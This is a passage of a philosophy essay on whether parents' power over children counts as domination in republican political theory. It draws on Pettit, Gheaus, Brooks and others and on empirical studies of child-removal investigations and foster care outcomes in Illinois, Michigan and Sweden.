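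The same difficulty arises for a child whose intellectual disability means she will never manage her own affairs. She is presumably in one of Pettit's "other categories of people", but his argument from development does not apply to her. Locke's promise that parental power will end does not apply to her either, because he made an exception for people like her.

For a fourteen-year-old who will never understand a lease, the growing domain works better than Pettit's reason, because it depends on what she can do now. She may know exactly whom she wants to see on Saturday, and that choice should then be hers, even if her domain never gets much bigger. "Growing" is slightly misleading in her case, and it would be a mistake to treat her few choices as practice for something else.

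Her situation also makes Pettit's omission in *Just Freedom* more serious. He approvingly quotes Cicero there as saying that liberty must be equal throughout or it is not liberty. Brooks says this leaves republicanism with a "child justice gap" that other theories of freedom do not have. If freedom is non-interference, for example, a locked door takes away a child's freedom just as it does an adult's.

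In *Just Freedom?*, a review of Pettit's book, Nyholm (2014) notes that Pettit presents every question of justice as ultimately a question of what freedom demands, yet by his own admission ignores justice for children and intellectually disabled people. Nyholm thinks Pettit must either say that the basic requirements of justice apply only to able-minded adults, which Nyholm finds implausible, or admit that justice involves more than freedom as non-domination. Nyholm recommends the second option. In *Care and its constraints*, Jørgensen argues that Pettit's arguments for limiting how much care the state must provide work only if one leaves out children and old people whose minds are failing.

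Pettit has a partial defence. A theory of who should control the state can reasonably leave out people who are too young to vote, and the passage in *Republicanism* shows that he wanted children protected. Brooks goes further and argues that children are not dominated at all if parents stay within limits that adult citizens control. Children's exclusion is also temporary, because they later become citizens, but Pettit cannot use this defence for people with severe lifelong disabilities, whose exclusion is permanent.

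A protected domain would bring both groups into the theory, but only for the choices they are able to make. A four-year-old cannot decide whether to have an operation, so on Pettit's definition nobody dominates her in that choice. Someone else has to make it, and she needs protection in case they choose badly. Republicans can follow Nyholm and base that protection on a value other than freedom, or they can revise the definition so that a person is also dominated by anyone who decides for her without being forced to serve her interests.

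## Is power over a child acceptable if it must serve the child's interests?

On Gheaus's revised definition, roughly, adults dominate a child if they can interfere arbitrarily in the child's life in ways that affect the child's interests. The child need not be able to make the choice herself, so the definition covers newborns as well as teenagers. Power over a child is domination unless the child's own interests fully justify how that power is organised.

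She sets aside the tests of known rules and of control by the people affected because children lack the authority to shape either, and she would say the same of adults whose mental illness has compromised their autonomy. She also argues that republicans should worry about child-rearing because children's interests matter as much as adults', so it makes sense to judge power over children by how it can affect those interests.

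### What Pettit's definition requires

Gheaus credits Pettit's *Republicanism* for her definition of domination, which says that x dominates y if and only if x holds power over y "in a way that fails to track y's well-being". Pettit restates the book's definition in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006), and his version differs from hers in ways that matter for parents.

Pettit says interference is arbitrary to the extent that it is not forced to track the other person's interests. He corrects a critic, Christopher McMahon, for leaving out the word "forced", because power can track someone's interests by luck. Without that word, the definition would imply that a kindly master does not dominate slaves who are doing well under him. Gheaus does not want this result either, since she objects to anyone being able to set back another person's interests "with impunity". Her account is closer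 to Pettit's than the sentence she quotes is, although she does not always keep to it.

By "interests", Pettit also means those that people are ready to avow, "according to their own judgments". He compares someone who interferes on these terms to the sailors who obeyed Ulysses' order to keep him tied to the mast. For Pettit, then, someone who is forced to track people's interests is thereby under their control. Gheaus replaces avowed interests with well-being, but a court could force a parent to serve a child's well-being without giving the child any control.

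This change makes it harder to maintain Pettit's claim that whether power is arbitrary is a question of fact. He insists on that claim so that people with different values can agree about who dominates whom and disagree only about how bad it is. Anybody can find out that Tess wants to see Irene. It is harder to settle whether the visits are good for her, and people who prize independence may well disagree with people who prize family loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if "arbitrary" has moral content, the republican theory of freedom collapses into a general account of the human good.

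But avowals would not work for children either, because babies avow nothing and older children avow much of what their parents have taught them to. Pettit concedes that the state has no authority to intervene where a shared religious belief supports husbands' power over their wives and people are not disposed to avow an interest in changing this. A father who brought up his daughter to want only what he wanted would be safe from state intervention for a similar reason. Pettit's remark about children's interests in the passage Brooks quotes does not mention avowal and is closer to what Gheaus has in mind.

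### Well-being and respect

Gheaus divides children's interests into two kinds. Well-being interests include safety, shelter, food, healthcare, education, and close relationships with people the child can trust. Children have a right to an adequate level of these goods, though not to the most that anyone could provide. Respect interests concern the child's standing as someone who can become autonomous. They include getting what the child needs to become autonomous and making decisions now as far as the child is able.

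The test must count a child's interest in making her own choices as well as her well-being. A father might keep his daughter healthy, cheerful and well taught, but never let her choose a friend. If well-being were the only measure, he could defend himself by pointing out how happy she was.

Gheaus also notes that small children cannot refuse what adults owe them. An adult can turn down a meal or a medical treatment, but a three-year-old has no authority to turn down either. Parents therefore exercise power even when they are only giving children their due, so they have to justify more than punishments and prohibitions. They cannot do this by showing that the child would be worse off with nobody, because very bad parents could show the same, and so could Roman fathers who were allowed to put their children to death.

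Gheaus discusses another respect interest, which the philosopher Matthew Clayton defends in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006). Children can grow up to object to how their parents treated them, so Clayton concludes that parents may not use a child to express their own values. They must teach her to respect other people's rights, but they may not deliberately enrol her in a religion or any other disputed view of how to live. Her freedom to leave the religion as an adult does not justify enrolling her, because by then she will have spent her childhood living by a view she rejects.

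Gheaus does not take a position on whether this interest exists. If it does, she says, parents who coerce or manipulate a child into following a way of life dominate the child, at least when the child does not need this for adequate well-being. Clayton's view is hard to accept in full, because a family that prays before meals can hardly avoid involving a small child, and some adults regret that their parents gave them no religion.

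In *A puzzle of liberal childrearing*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, Gheaus suggests a milder view, based on her childhood in Romania. Her parents told her what they believed and hoped she would agree. A neighbour and a grandmother, from different denominations, each took her to church. A teacher presented one religion after another with great sympathy, and she met plenty of atheists. Hardly anyone put pressure on her. She objects mainly to the legal power that lets parents keep other people's views from a child. This is a better republican objection than Clayton's, because the law could limit that power and still leave parents free to take their daughter to church.

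### Vaccines, circumcision and a gay child

One of Gheaus's two objections to parenthood as it now exists is that parents can set back their children's interests with impunity. Many legal systems let parents refuse vaccination for a child who is not at high risk of side effects. Many also let parents circumcise a child to preserve their culture. She knows of no law that stops homophobic parents from inflicting their attitudes on a gay child. She thinks any of these powers is hard to defend fully without appealing to the parents' interests.

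Many liberals object when parents use such powers, but Gheaus thinks republicans should object even when parents do not use them. Suppose a couple have their son vaccinated on schedule in a country that lets parents refuse. He gets the same injections he would have had under a compulsory programme, so a liberal who looks only at how parents use their power has no grounds to object. On Gheaus's account, his parents still dominate him in this respect, because his protection against measles depends on what they happen to believe.

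The law could easily remove this power by letting a doctor decide whether a child has a medical reason to go without a vaccine. Some children would be slightly worse off, since a mother who rightly suspected that her daughter would react badly might have to spend weeks persuading the doctor. Gheaus accepts such losses, and says republicans should be willing to sacrifice some of children's other interests to make child-rearing less dominating. This can fit with her defining domination by reference to children's interests, because children cannot choose their parents, and giving up a slightly better result under good parents protects them in case their parents are bad.

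Circumcision is harder, because the parties disagree about what the boy's interests are. His parents may sincerely believe that belonging to their community is one of the best things they can give him, and could count it as a well-being interest. Gheaus objects to parents expressing their values through a child when this is bad for the child, so she has to judge how much belonging is worth. His respect interests provide a firmer argument for waiting, since he could choose circumcision at eighteen but cannot reverse it. His parents could answer that joining the community as an adult is not the same as having always belonged.

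The gay child's interest is clear, but it is hard to find a remedy that would protect it. A court cannot order a father to stop being ashamed of his son. Samantha Brennan and Colin Macleod, whom Gheaus cites, argue that homophobic parents have no moral right to raise children, but taking a fifteen-year-old from his home could easily hurt him more than his father's remarks do. Parents' power also affects boys whose parents would be kind, because a boy who cannot tell how his parents will react has good reason to hide that he is gay for as long as he depends on them.

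### Licensing parents

Gheaus also objects to how the law assigns custody. The law normally gives a child to her biological parents without testing them, although it tests people who want to adopt. It never refuses biological parents custody merely because someone else is willing to raise the child and would do it better. They keep her unless the authorities detect abuse or neglect, and a good deal of bad parenting goes unnoticed. Gheaus concludes that the law gives weight to adults' wish to be parents, when ideally it should choose whoever is most likely to advance the child's interests.

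Gheaus thinks this strongly supports licensing parents in principle, but she has serious doubts about the practice. Experts keep changing their minds about how to raise children, so a reliable test of who will do it best is unlikely. Refusing a licence could separate a child from parents with whom the child already has a valuable relationship. Much parenting happens at home, where inspectors could not watch closely without spoiling the intimacy that children need. It is also unclear how a state would make everyone comply. Gheaus says she does not know whether these difficulties are conclusive.

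Even a perfect test for licensing parents would not satisfy a republican, because it would only select people of better character, who would still dominate their children. Gheaus argues that those who advance a child's interests the most hold power over her "in the least arbitrary way", but this follows only if one drops Pettit's requirement that power be "forced" to track the interests of those subject to it. Two mothers with the same legal rights are equally free to fail their children, even if one of them is much less likely to do so.

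A parenting licence could protect a child more if it came with conditions and the state could withdraw it, as it can withdraw a doctor's licence. The protection would then come from the conditions, and the state could impose those on all parents without first choosing who may be a parent.

### Does the adult's interest in parenting count?

In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), Brighouse and Swift defend a dual-interest view, on which the interests of both the child and the adult help determine who has the right to parent. They had argued in *Family Values* (2014) that many people cannot flourish fully without raising a child. A parent is responsible for someone who cannot leave, whose mind the parent inevitably shapes, and who loves the parent spontaneously and unconditionally. Brighouse and Swift think no friendship or marriage can replace this relationship. If every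 child went to the best available parent, competent people might have nobody to raise. They also think that a child with good enough parents has no right to better ones.

Brighouse and Swift do not let adults' interests decide what parents may do with a child once they have her. They think parents have rights only so that they can do their job, and that the child's interests settle what the job requires. Parents may keep other people away only to the extent that disrupting the child's family relationships would be bad for her. So Brighouse and Swift would give Tess's father no more right to end her Saturdays with Irene than Gheaus would, unless those Saturdays were damaging Tess's life with him.

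Gheaus (2017), in *Sufficientarian Parenting Must be Child-Centered*, denies that the adult's interest should count even in deciding who becomes a parent. She argues that children have full moral status, so there is a strong presumption that nobody may claim authority over them by appealing to his or her own interests. Because being a parent involves a great deal of authority, she concludes that there is a strong presumption that would-be parents' interests cannot give them a right to it.

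In *The best available parent*, Gheaus develops the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's idea that the right to raise a child belongs to whoever, among the people willing, would best serve the child's interests. She compares parents with rescuers. In an emergency, it would be wrong to let competent but slow volunteers go ahead of faster rescuers while the victims suffered for longer, even if helping would be the most worthwhile thing the volunteers ever did. Similarly, if Bridget would get far more than Ann out of having authority over their severely disabled sibling, that doesn't give Bridget a better claim to it.

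Gheaus suspects that people accept the dual-interest view mainly because they are used to children who already have parents. To test this, she imagines a world where storks bring babies, who have no prior relationship with anyone. You want to raise one and would do it adequately, but other people are willing and would do it better. She thinks that letting you take the baby would be unjust to the baby, however much you would gain.

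Brighouse and Swift reply that children's interests include the interests they will have later, and most children will grow up to want children of their own. Over her whole life, a girl may do better under a system that gives her a good enough parent and later lets her be one. Gheaus objects that a child who dies young never gets this compensation, and neither does one who grows up unfit to be a parent, possibly because of how she was raised. She also imagines emergencies that recur until everyone has been both victim and rescuer. She thinks letting slow rescuers take part would disrespect the victims each time, even if everyone gained overall.

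Some people never want children, so the lifetime argument doesn't apply to them. For such cases, Brighouse and Swift imagine a parent who admits that somebody else would have done a better job, but says that raising the child was wonderful and that he was good enough. They doubt that the child has a complaint. That seems right if the difference was small. Gheaus partly agrees. She suggests ignoring trivial extras, such as slightly nicer lullabies, but would count even small protections from harm, such as being better at comforting a child whose cat has died. Children are often hurt in small ways, so on her view a competent person could lose the chance to raise a child because of differences that nobody could measure.

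Gheaus's view would change less in practice than one might expect. It applies when someone first acquires the right to parent. A child attached to adequate parents would usually lose more by leaving them than better parents could make up for. Few loving people would want to become parents if a stronger candidate could take the child at any time. Even at birth, a baby has a relationship with the woman who carried her, which often makes that woman the best parent available. The clearest practical effect would be in custody disputes, where a court would consider the child's interests and give no weight to an adult's wish to be a parent. Gheaus also worries that the view could add to the injustice of poverty by taking the right to parent from people who lack the means to do it well. She says they are owed compensation that might enable them to be the best parents for their children.

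Brighouse and Swift also consider the republican objection. They say that adults have no interest in exercising authority over a child for its own sake, and that anyone who became a parent to control somebody would be missing the point of being a parent. This does not answer the objection, because a slave is dominated whatever his master's reasons for wanting him.

Their distinction between getting custody and using it is a much better answer. A judge who took the job for the salary must still decide cases by the law. If parents could use their power only in the child's interests, and somebody enforced this, their having wanted a baby for their own happiness would hardly affect the child's freedom. Gheaus may be right that justice requires a better way of choosing parents, but how well parents are chosen doesn't determine whether their child is protected from domination.

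### Who decides what her interests are?

Forcing parents to serve a child's interests requires someone to decide what those interests are. Gheaus's doubts about licensing apply here too. If experts cannot agree on what makes an excellent parent, a judge cannot reliably say which of two schools or bedtimes is better for a particular child. *The best available parent* raises the deeper difficulty that a child's values and preferences depend partly on who brings her up. The daughter of two musicians may come to need music in a way she never would have on a farm. A court would then be judging her parents by interests they helped to create.

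People agree much more about what is terrible for children than about what is good for them. The standard can therefore protect a child well against starvation or untreated illness, but it offers less help with the everyday decisions that make up most of a parent's power. For some of those decisions, the child's respect interests are easier to apply than her well-being interests. A court could rule that Tess is old enough to choose how to spend her Saturdays without deciding whether Irene is good for her.

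### Could the same standard apply to adults?

Suppose a government gave every adult smoker a health guardian, who could search the smoker's house and confiscate cigarettes. A court would dismiss any guardian who failed to promote the smoker's well-being. If being forced to promote a person's well-being were enough to prevent domination, these guardians would not dominate the smokers.

No republican could accept this, because it is the paternalism that Pettit calls an exemplar of domination. The court would ensure that the guardians were competent and conscientious, but the smokers would still have no say. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit similarly favors theories that justify a state by the will of the people it governs over those that justify it by its benefits. His version of interest-tracking would protect the smokers, because a guardian would have to follow the interests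 the smokers avowed. Gheaus's version would not protect them if it measured only well-being.

One solution is to apply Gheaus's standard only to people who lack the authority to decide for themselves. She introduces it this way, and this group already includes some adults. But "domination" would then mean one thing the day before Tess's eighteenth birthday and another the day after. The power to decide who lacks that authority would also become very dangerous. A health guardian would only have to convince a court that addiction had impaired the smoker's judgement.

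It would be better to keep a single standard and rely on respect interests, which grow as a person becomes able to decide. A competent adult has an interest in making all the choices that concern only her own life, so a guardian forced to serve her interests would have to let her smoke. A toddler has this interest in very few choices, and Tess has it in many. The same test would then forbid paternalism towards the smoker, allow it towards the toddler, and allow some of it towards Tess.

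This works only if respect interests take priority whenever the person can make the choice, and Gheaus does not say that they do. If a court could weigh them against well-being, a large enough gain in health would justify taking the smoker's cigarettes. Tess's father could also send Irene away by showing that his daughter would be somewhat happier with friends her own age.

Even with that priority in place, the standard only describes what parents must be made to do, and someone outside the family must be able to enforce it.

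## Does state oversight make a parent's power non-arbitrary?

The state is the obvious outside check on parents' power, since it can take children away from parents who beat or starve them. Pettit expects it to serve as one, and in *Republicanism* he calls for safeguards against abuse by parents and teachers. He says little about the decisions the state leaves to parents. Brooks tries to show that these need not involve domination either.

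### Parents, police officers and judges

Brooks starts from the republican claim that interference is not always domination. A law against theft interferes with everyone, but for Pettit it makes nobody unfree as long as citizens have discursive control over it, meaning a standing in public reasoning that lets them shape and challenge the rules they live under. They must be able to argue about the rules, have access to the places where those arguments happen, and count as competent when they speak.

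Few people had any hand in the law on tax evasion, and many could not follow the debate if they tried. Brooks holds that the law still binds them legitimately, because citizens in general can take part in the debate. He applies the same standard to parents. Citizens can settle through public reasoning that parents must feed their children but may decide whether to give them meat, and that parents may bring them up in any religion or none. A mother who raises her son as a vegetarian is using discretion that her fellow citizens control, so she has legitimate authority over him and her power is not arbitrary.

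Brooks compares parents with police officers and judges. Two officers may disagree about whether to search a suspect, and two judges about whether to imprison an offender. Brooks thinks that none of them dominates anyone as long as they follow rules that citizens control. If citizens dislike the differences, they can tighten the rules. Pettit himself accepts that good laws often give officials wide discretion.

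Brooks also draws on Pettit's support for restorative justice, in which an offender who admits guilt meets the victim and they agree on how the offender will make amends. Pettit likes the process because the offender faces interference without domination. But the offender can reject the agreement and go to an ordinary court, an option that a child who rejects her parents' terms usually lacks.

An obvious objection is that children have no part in the public reasoning that is supposed to protect them. Brooks considers three versions of this objection. One is that children have no say in the rules now, and he replies that the same is true of any adult who stays out of a particular debate. Another is that children are unable to take part, and he replies that adults also lack the knowledge for some debates and that children's inability is temporary.

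He finds it harder to answer the complaint that the rules exclude children as a group. Part of his reply is that parents do not set their own limits, since these come from citizens' reasoning. He adds that nearly all children grow up and can then help control the kinds of interference they faced when young, as well as the rules for raising their own children.

### What a suspect can do and a child cannot

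Brooks's replies do not distinguish helping to make a rule from being able to challenge what someone does under it. A shopkeeper who knows nothing about tax law can still appeal against her tax bill, with an accountant's help if she needs it. A suspect can ask for a lawyer, complain about the officer, or sue. In many countries a court can throw out evidence from an unlawful search. A four-year-old can do nothing comparable when her father makes a decision about her.

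The rules for officials also cover their reasons. An officer normally needs grounds for a search, and a judge has to explain a sentence so that a higher court can review it. The rules for parents mostly set outer limits, so Tess's father owes nobody a reason for ending her Saturdays with Irene. Imagine an officer who could search any house in town whenever he liked, provided he broke nothing. Republicans would say he dominated the whole town, even if the citizens had voted to give him this power.

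Parents' power also differs from police power in who sets its limits. Voters know that an officer could stop them next week, but they will never be children again, and many of them are parents. Most voters remember being young and want children to do well, but children then depend on the goodwill of the people who hold power over them, which republicans don't accept as a check.

A say in adulthood comes too late to help with this. If Tess, at thirty, persuades the legislature to give children a right to see their former carers, she will help other children, but she will have lost her own Saturdays sixteen years earlier. Brooks's reply would work better if domination depended on how fair the rules were over a whole life rather than on who is at whose mercy now.

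Brooks's discussion of the liberal critics Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky gives another reason for worry. They say liberals mainly want people to escape domination by leaving, while republicans mainly want them to have a voice. A badly treated employee, for example, might find another job or take the complaint to a tribunal. Brooks concedes that children cannot leave their families by their own efforts. Young children cannot use a voice either, so they have neither protection.

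Public limits reduce parents' power, but Brooks's argument doesn't show that the discretion parents keep is harmless. It would be harmless only if someone could challenge a parent's decisions on the child's behalf. An older child could sometimes do this herself. A baby would need a doctor, a relative or a lawyer, and the law would have to specify which decisions these people could challenge.

### Basic interests and best interests

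In *Democratic Justice* (1999), the political theorist Ian Shapiro proposes dividing those decisions between the state and parents. The state is responsible for children's basic interests, roughly what they need to survive and to grow into adults who can support themselves and take part in a democracy. These include safety, food, health care and schooling. Parents are responsible for children's best interests, which means helping each child have as good a life as possible. If the two conflict, basic interests come first.

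Under this division, a court could order a blood transfusion that parents refused on religious grounds, but it could not order them to replace their child's football with violin lessons. The division suits what each side is likely to know, because officials can learn what measles does to children in general but are much less likely to know that a particular boy hates team games. The division also means that neither parents nor officials hold all the power over a child.

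But the division guarantees children only a minimum of protection. Tess can grow up healthy, educated and able to vote without ever seeing Irene again, so her father would still decide whether she sees her. Shapiro's scheme would stop him from doing the worst things a parent can do, but it would leave him with the power that made her case a problem.

The line is also hard to draw. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to teach their children at home after the eighth grade, although state law required schooling until sixteen. An eighth-grade education may be enough for somebody who stays on an Amish farm, but it prepares a child poorly for leaving. Shapiro and the philosopher Richard Arneson have argued that the Court was wrong. Settling the matter requires deciding whether a child's basic interests include a realistic chance of living differently from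 her parents.

### Do parents' rights come before the state?

Many defenders of *Yoder* would object that Shapiro lets the state grant authority that was never the state's to give. Moschella, in *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights*, argues that parents have their authority by nature and that the law only recognises it. She means that parents' authority does not depend on the state's, and that the state's authority over children is secondary. She does not mean that families once existed without any political community.

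Moschella starts from the idea that people owe more to those who are closest to them and depend on them most. A child's closest relationship at first is with her biological parents, and nobody else can give her their love, by which Moschella means a firm commitment to her well-being. They can fulfil that commitment only by raising her themselves, unless there are strong reasons, for the child's sake, for others to raise her. Raising her means making decisions for her, so they must have the authority to do so. Adoptive parents get the same authority by taking on the same commitment.

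Moschella compares the family with a sovereign state. Other countries should not force a government to change its policies merely because they know better ones, though they may act against egregious abuses of human rights. Similarly, the state should override parents only for genuine abuse or neglect, or if they raise a child in a way that seriously threatens public order, for example by training her as a criminal. Where the state has a compelling interest, such as preparing children for citizenship, it should use the least restrictive means. She would also let parents withdraw their children from particular school reading books they thought undermined the family's faith.

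Even if Moschella is right about where parental authority comes from, that authority may still involve domination. Republicans ask whether anyone can check a power, and a natural power can go unchecked as easily as one that a legislature created. Her own comparison with non-intervention between countries shows this. If a dictator treats his people decently and other countries rightly stay out, his subjects are still at his mercy. The principle of non-intervention may be a good one, but it protects them only from other countries.

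Like Locke's, Moschella's argument rests on what parents owe the child, which makes it harder to deny that others may judge whether parents are providing it. She allows such judgements only in extreme cases. She defends this limit better when she discusses the state's own record, denying that officials are more likely than parents to know what is good for a child or to care about it. She says closer oversight might catch some abuse, but only by doing irreparable harm to many loving families, including to the trust between parents and children.

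### Who checks the state?

Republicans cannot dismiss the worry that state oversight could itself dominate families, because they fear the state's power as well as private power. Pettit distinguishes domination by other people from domination by a government that its citizens do not control. An agency that can enter a home, question the children and take them away could easily end a father's unchecked power over his child but subject the whole family to unchecked power of its own.

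Richard Wexler, who runs an American advocacy group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, says in Youth Today's *Children suffer when child welfare ignores the evidence base* (2026) that more than a third of American children, and more than half of Black children, will go through a child abuse investigation before they turn eighteen. More than 170,000 children enter foster care each year. Wexler says that the allegations are almost always false or mistake poverty for neglect. Official figures fall short of that claim. In 2016, investigators found too little evidence to support three-quarters of reports, and some of those reports may still have been true.

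*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2022) describes how Michigan investigates suspected child abuse. The local office usually gives each report to the next investigator in the rotation. Investigators then answer 22 questions about the child's risk, some of which are open to interpretation, such as whether the main carer can put the child's needs first. According to earlier research that the paper cites, investigators often adjust their answers until the score matches what they already think. Because they can do this, the written procedure does not constrain them in the way that Lovett's account of arbitrary power requires.

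Investigators in the same area differ in how often they remove children. The average investigator did so in about 3 per cent of cases. A lenient one, at the tenth percentile, had a removal rate 2.1 percentage points below the local average, and a strict one, at the ninetieth, had a rate 2.4 points above it. Part of that spread is chance, but Gross and Baron's estimates imply that getting the strict investigator instead of the lenient one raised a child's risk of removal by about two percentage points, which is large when the usual risk is so low. Whether a family kept its child could therefore depend on which investigator was next in the rotation.

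Parents have some protection, because a judge reviews removals and decides when the child may go home. But half of the removals in Michigan happened within ten days of an investigation starting, and 83 per cent of investigations in Gross and Baron's data involved children from low-income families, who are unlikely to have a lawyer ready.

The child then has a new guardian. In Michigan, 60 per cent of foster children lived in more than one placement and 17 per cent lived in at least four. Gross and Baron cite an official figure that 0.71 per cent of the state's foster children were maltreated in care. Wexler cites decades of research that found abuse in at least a quarter to a third of foster homes. The two figures measure different things, and the official one counts only abuse that the authorities find out about. A foster child has at least as much need as Tess of someone outside the household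 who can act for her.

### Foster care in Illinois and Michigan

Whether oversight forces parents to serve a child's interests depends partly on whether foster care, the state's strongest sanction, benefits her. A simple comparison of foster children with other children cannot show this, because children usually enter care from worse homes and might have done badly anyway. Economists have addressed this problem by using the assignment of investigators by rotation, which is nearly random.

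Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, used this method in Illinois. Some investigators there were stricter than others, and families got one or the other more or less at random. If the children whom strict investigators handled later did worse, and the investigators affected them only through removal, the extra removals were probably the cause. In its simplest form, the estimate is

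effect of removal = (average outcome with strict investigators − average outcome with lenient ones) ÷ (removal rate of strict investigators − removal rate of lenient ones).

Suppose strict investigators remove 30 of every 100 children they investigate, and lenient ones remove 20. Later, 20 of every 100 children investigated by the strict group appear in juvenile court, compared with 17 of every 100 investigated by the lenient group. The ten extra removals came with three extra court appearances, so removal raised the risk by 30 percentage points for the children whom only strict investigators would remove.

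The method measures the effect only on marginal children, whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would leave at home. It does not measure the effect on children in such danger that every investigator would remove them. It also assumes that a strict investigator would remove any child a lenient one would.

Doyle studied children, mostly aged five to fifteen, whose families received public medical insurance and were first investigated between 1990 and 2001. Among 15,039 children in the county that includes Chicago, 17 per cent appeared in juvenile court, and removal raised the chance of appearing there by an estimated 35 percentage points (standard error 14). Among 20,091 girls across the state, removal raised the chance of a teenage birth by an estimated 29 percentage points (standard error 17). Among 30,415 young adults, it cut quarterly earnings by an estimated $1,296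 (standard error $626).

These are very large effects, and Doyle warns against taking their size literally. The estimated loss of earnings is larger than the sample's average quarterly earnings of $1,044. Still, the results make it unlikely that removal greatly benefited marginal children in these parts of their lives. A later paper, *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle 2008), found that marginal children in Illinois were two to three times more likely to enter the adult criminal justice system if they had gone into care. Neither result shows whether the children were safer from abuse, which is the main reason for removing them.

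Gross and Baron applied the same method to Michigan and found nearly the opposite. The 2021 version of their paper covers 242,233 investigations of 186,250 schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. Removal cut a marginal child's chance of later being reported as a victim of abuse or neglect by 13.2 percentage points, from 25.5 per cent. It raised school attendance by about ten days a year and mathematics scores by 0.36 standard deviations, though the mathematics result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Juvenile court cases also seemed to fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Their follow-up, *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?*, found that removal in Michigan substantially reduced adult arrests, convictions and imprisonment.

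| | Illinois (Doyle) | Michigan (Gross and Baron) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigations | 1990–2001 | 2008–2016 |
| Effect on juvenile court cases | Up 35 percentage points | Probably down, but imprecise |
| Other effects | Lower earnings, probably more teenage births | Fewer reports of abuse, better attendance, probably better mathematics |
| Children with three or more foster homes | 45 per cent (in 1998) | 31 per cent |

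Gross and Baron think the most likely explanation is that foster care itself was different. The median stay was over two years longer in Illinois than in Michigan, and children in Illinois moved between homes more often. National policy also changed in the meantime, with more pressure to shorten stays and to place children with relatives. Gross and Baron found less evidence that the marginal children in the two states differed in ways that would explain the results.

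In Michigan, Gross and Baron found no clear difference in the first year, when most of the removed children were still in care. The benefits appeared several years after removal, when most of the children were back with their birth parents. To get them back, the parents had to satisfy a judge that they had made enough changes, such as treating an addiction or finding somewhere to live, and they received help to do so. Offering families services without removing the child had little measurable effect.

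This is the best evidence here that oversight can make parents serve a child's interests. The parents had to answer to someone who could refuse to return their child, and many of them seem to have become better parents as a result. But this required removing the child first, which is far too drastic a response to most bad decisions. No sensible official would take Tess into care to save her Saturdays with Irene, because removal would harm her more than losing them would. Her father knows this, so the threat of removal does little to check his decision.

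### More recent evidence

Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes* (Bald, Chyn and colleagues, 2019, revised 2026) also estimates the effect of removal from investigators' differing tendencies. According to Gross and Baron, the earlier version found substantial gains for girls under six and no clear effect on other groups. They object that it included only cases in which the investigator had found enough evidence of abuse. Since the investigator also influences removal, the children in the sample may no longer be comparable.

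In *Surviving Childhood* (2025), Helénsdotter compared 26,579 Swedish cases using differences between judges rather than investigators. She found that court-ordered removal greatly increased deaths among children in marginal cases, mainly through suicides while they were still in care. Wexler reports that removed children were more than four times as likely to die by the age of twenty. In a 2024 University of Gothenburg press release, *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal*, Helénsdotter warns that her findings are not a reason to stop court-ordered care, and that voluntary placements may work very differently.

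In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, Frank Edwards, Kelley Fong and Robert Apel compared foster care records with 24,108 deaths that US states had attributed to abuse or neglect between 2010 and 2023. Higher rates of entry into care were not associated with fewer deaths. Wexler takes this as proof that removing more children would save no lives.

That goes too far, because a state might remove more children in response to rising deaths, which could hide any lives the removals saved. Child Welfare Monitor's *How did peer reviewers let this one get by?* calls the study flawed and cites reporting from Texas that linked more deaths from abuse and neglect to a 40 per cent fall in removals, together with cuts to help for families at home. But it admits that there had been no good data to support or refute such fears.

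None of these studies can show whether the state dominates the families it oversees, because an agency that only did children good could still hold arbitrary power over their families. The studies do show that a power meant to protect children can help them in one place and badly harm them in another, so whoever gives the state this power also needs a way to detect harm and stop it.

### Someone to speak for the child

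One promising check is to give the child a lawyer. MIT Sloan's *Study finds better services dramatically help children in foster care* (2025) describes an experiment in Chile with a programme that gave children in care legal aid and social services. The children returned to their families sooner and did better in the long run, and the government spent less. Children in care need to be able to challenge the state but cannot do so alone, and the lawyers could do it for them. This answers part of the objection to Brooks, because a child too young to argue can still have a lawyer to argue for her.

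Tess has no such lawyer, since nobody suspects her father of abuse. A law could let her go to court without one. Washington State once allowed anyone to ask for visits with a child, and judges could grant the visits whenever they might serve the child's best interests. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the US Supreme Court sided with a mother who wanted to limit visits from her daughters' grandparents, and held that the judge had given too little weight to her wishes. English law is more open to such requests. Under the Children Act 1989, a child with sufficient understanding, or someone like Irene, can ask a court for permission to seek an order about whom the child sees.

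If Tess lived in England, her father might have to explain himself to a judge. That would be a real check on his power without removing her from his care. But Tess, at fourteen, would have to go to court against the man who is raising her and then go home with him after the hearing.

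## Can domination be removed from child-rearing, or only reduced?

Even if a court let Tess keep seeing Irene, her father could be cold to her for weeks, or make fun of Irene at dinner. Gheaus thinks no acceptable reform could take all such power away from parents. She argues that the law can greatly reduce domination in child-rearing, but that removing it altogether would do children too much harm.

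### Why parents need unchecked power

Parents make many decisions for their children, often in a hurry and without a break. These decisions often determine what the parent does too. For example, if a father has to buy food, his toddler goes shopping with him. Even a very good parent will sometimes put a trivial interest of his own ahead of one of the child's, and nobody could sensibly review every such choice. Gheaus's *Republican Families?* also cites Marilyn Friedman's point that carers have to deal with unpredictable situations. The abilities that let carers handle these situations for a child's benefit usually also let them interfere arbitrarily.

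Children also need to be close to the people who raise them, and people become close partly by sharing meals, a language and things to do. When their interests conflict, adults can agree to take turns, but a small child has no authority to agree to a compromise, so the parent decides for both. A father who loves hills may take his six-year-old walking when a swimming lesson would do her more good. Gheaus allows that the father might not dominate the girl by having this limited discretion, since she may gain more from the closeness than she loses by missing the lesson.

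But closeness requires parents to have much more discretion than this. Like Brighouse and Swift, she thinks closeness could not survive if other people constantly monitored parents, or if parents constantly monitored themselves. A father who had to record every time he raised his voice and explain it to an official each month might shout less, but he would be thinking about the record when his daughter wanted to tell him about a nightmare. But if nobody watches him, he can wrong her in many ways without being punished. So it is in children's interest that the people raising them have some dominating power, though not that they use it.

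An orphanage or a kibbutz would have the same problem of domination, because children there need close relationships too. The state could not avoid it by deciding every bedtime and meal itself, because children need affectionate human beings, rather than robots, to make such decisions for them.

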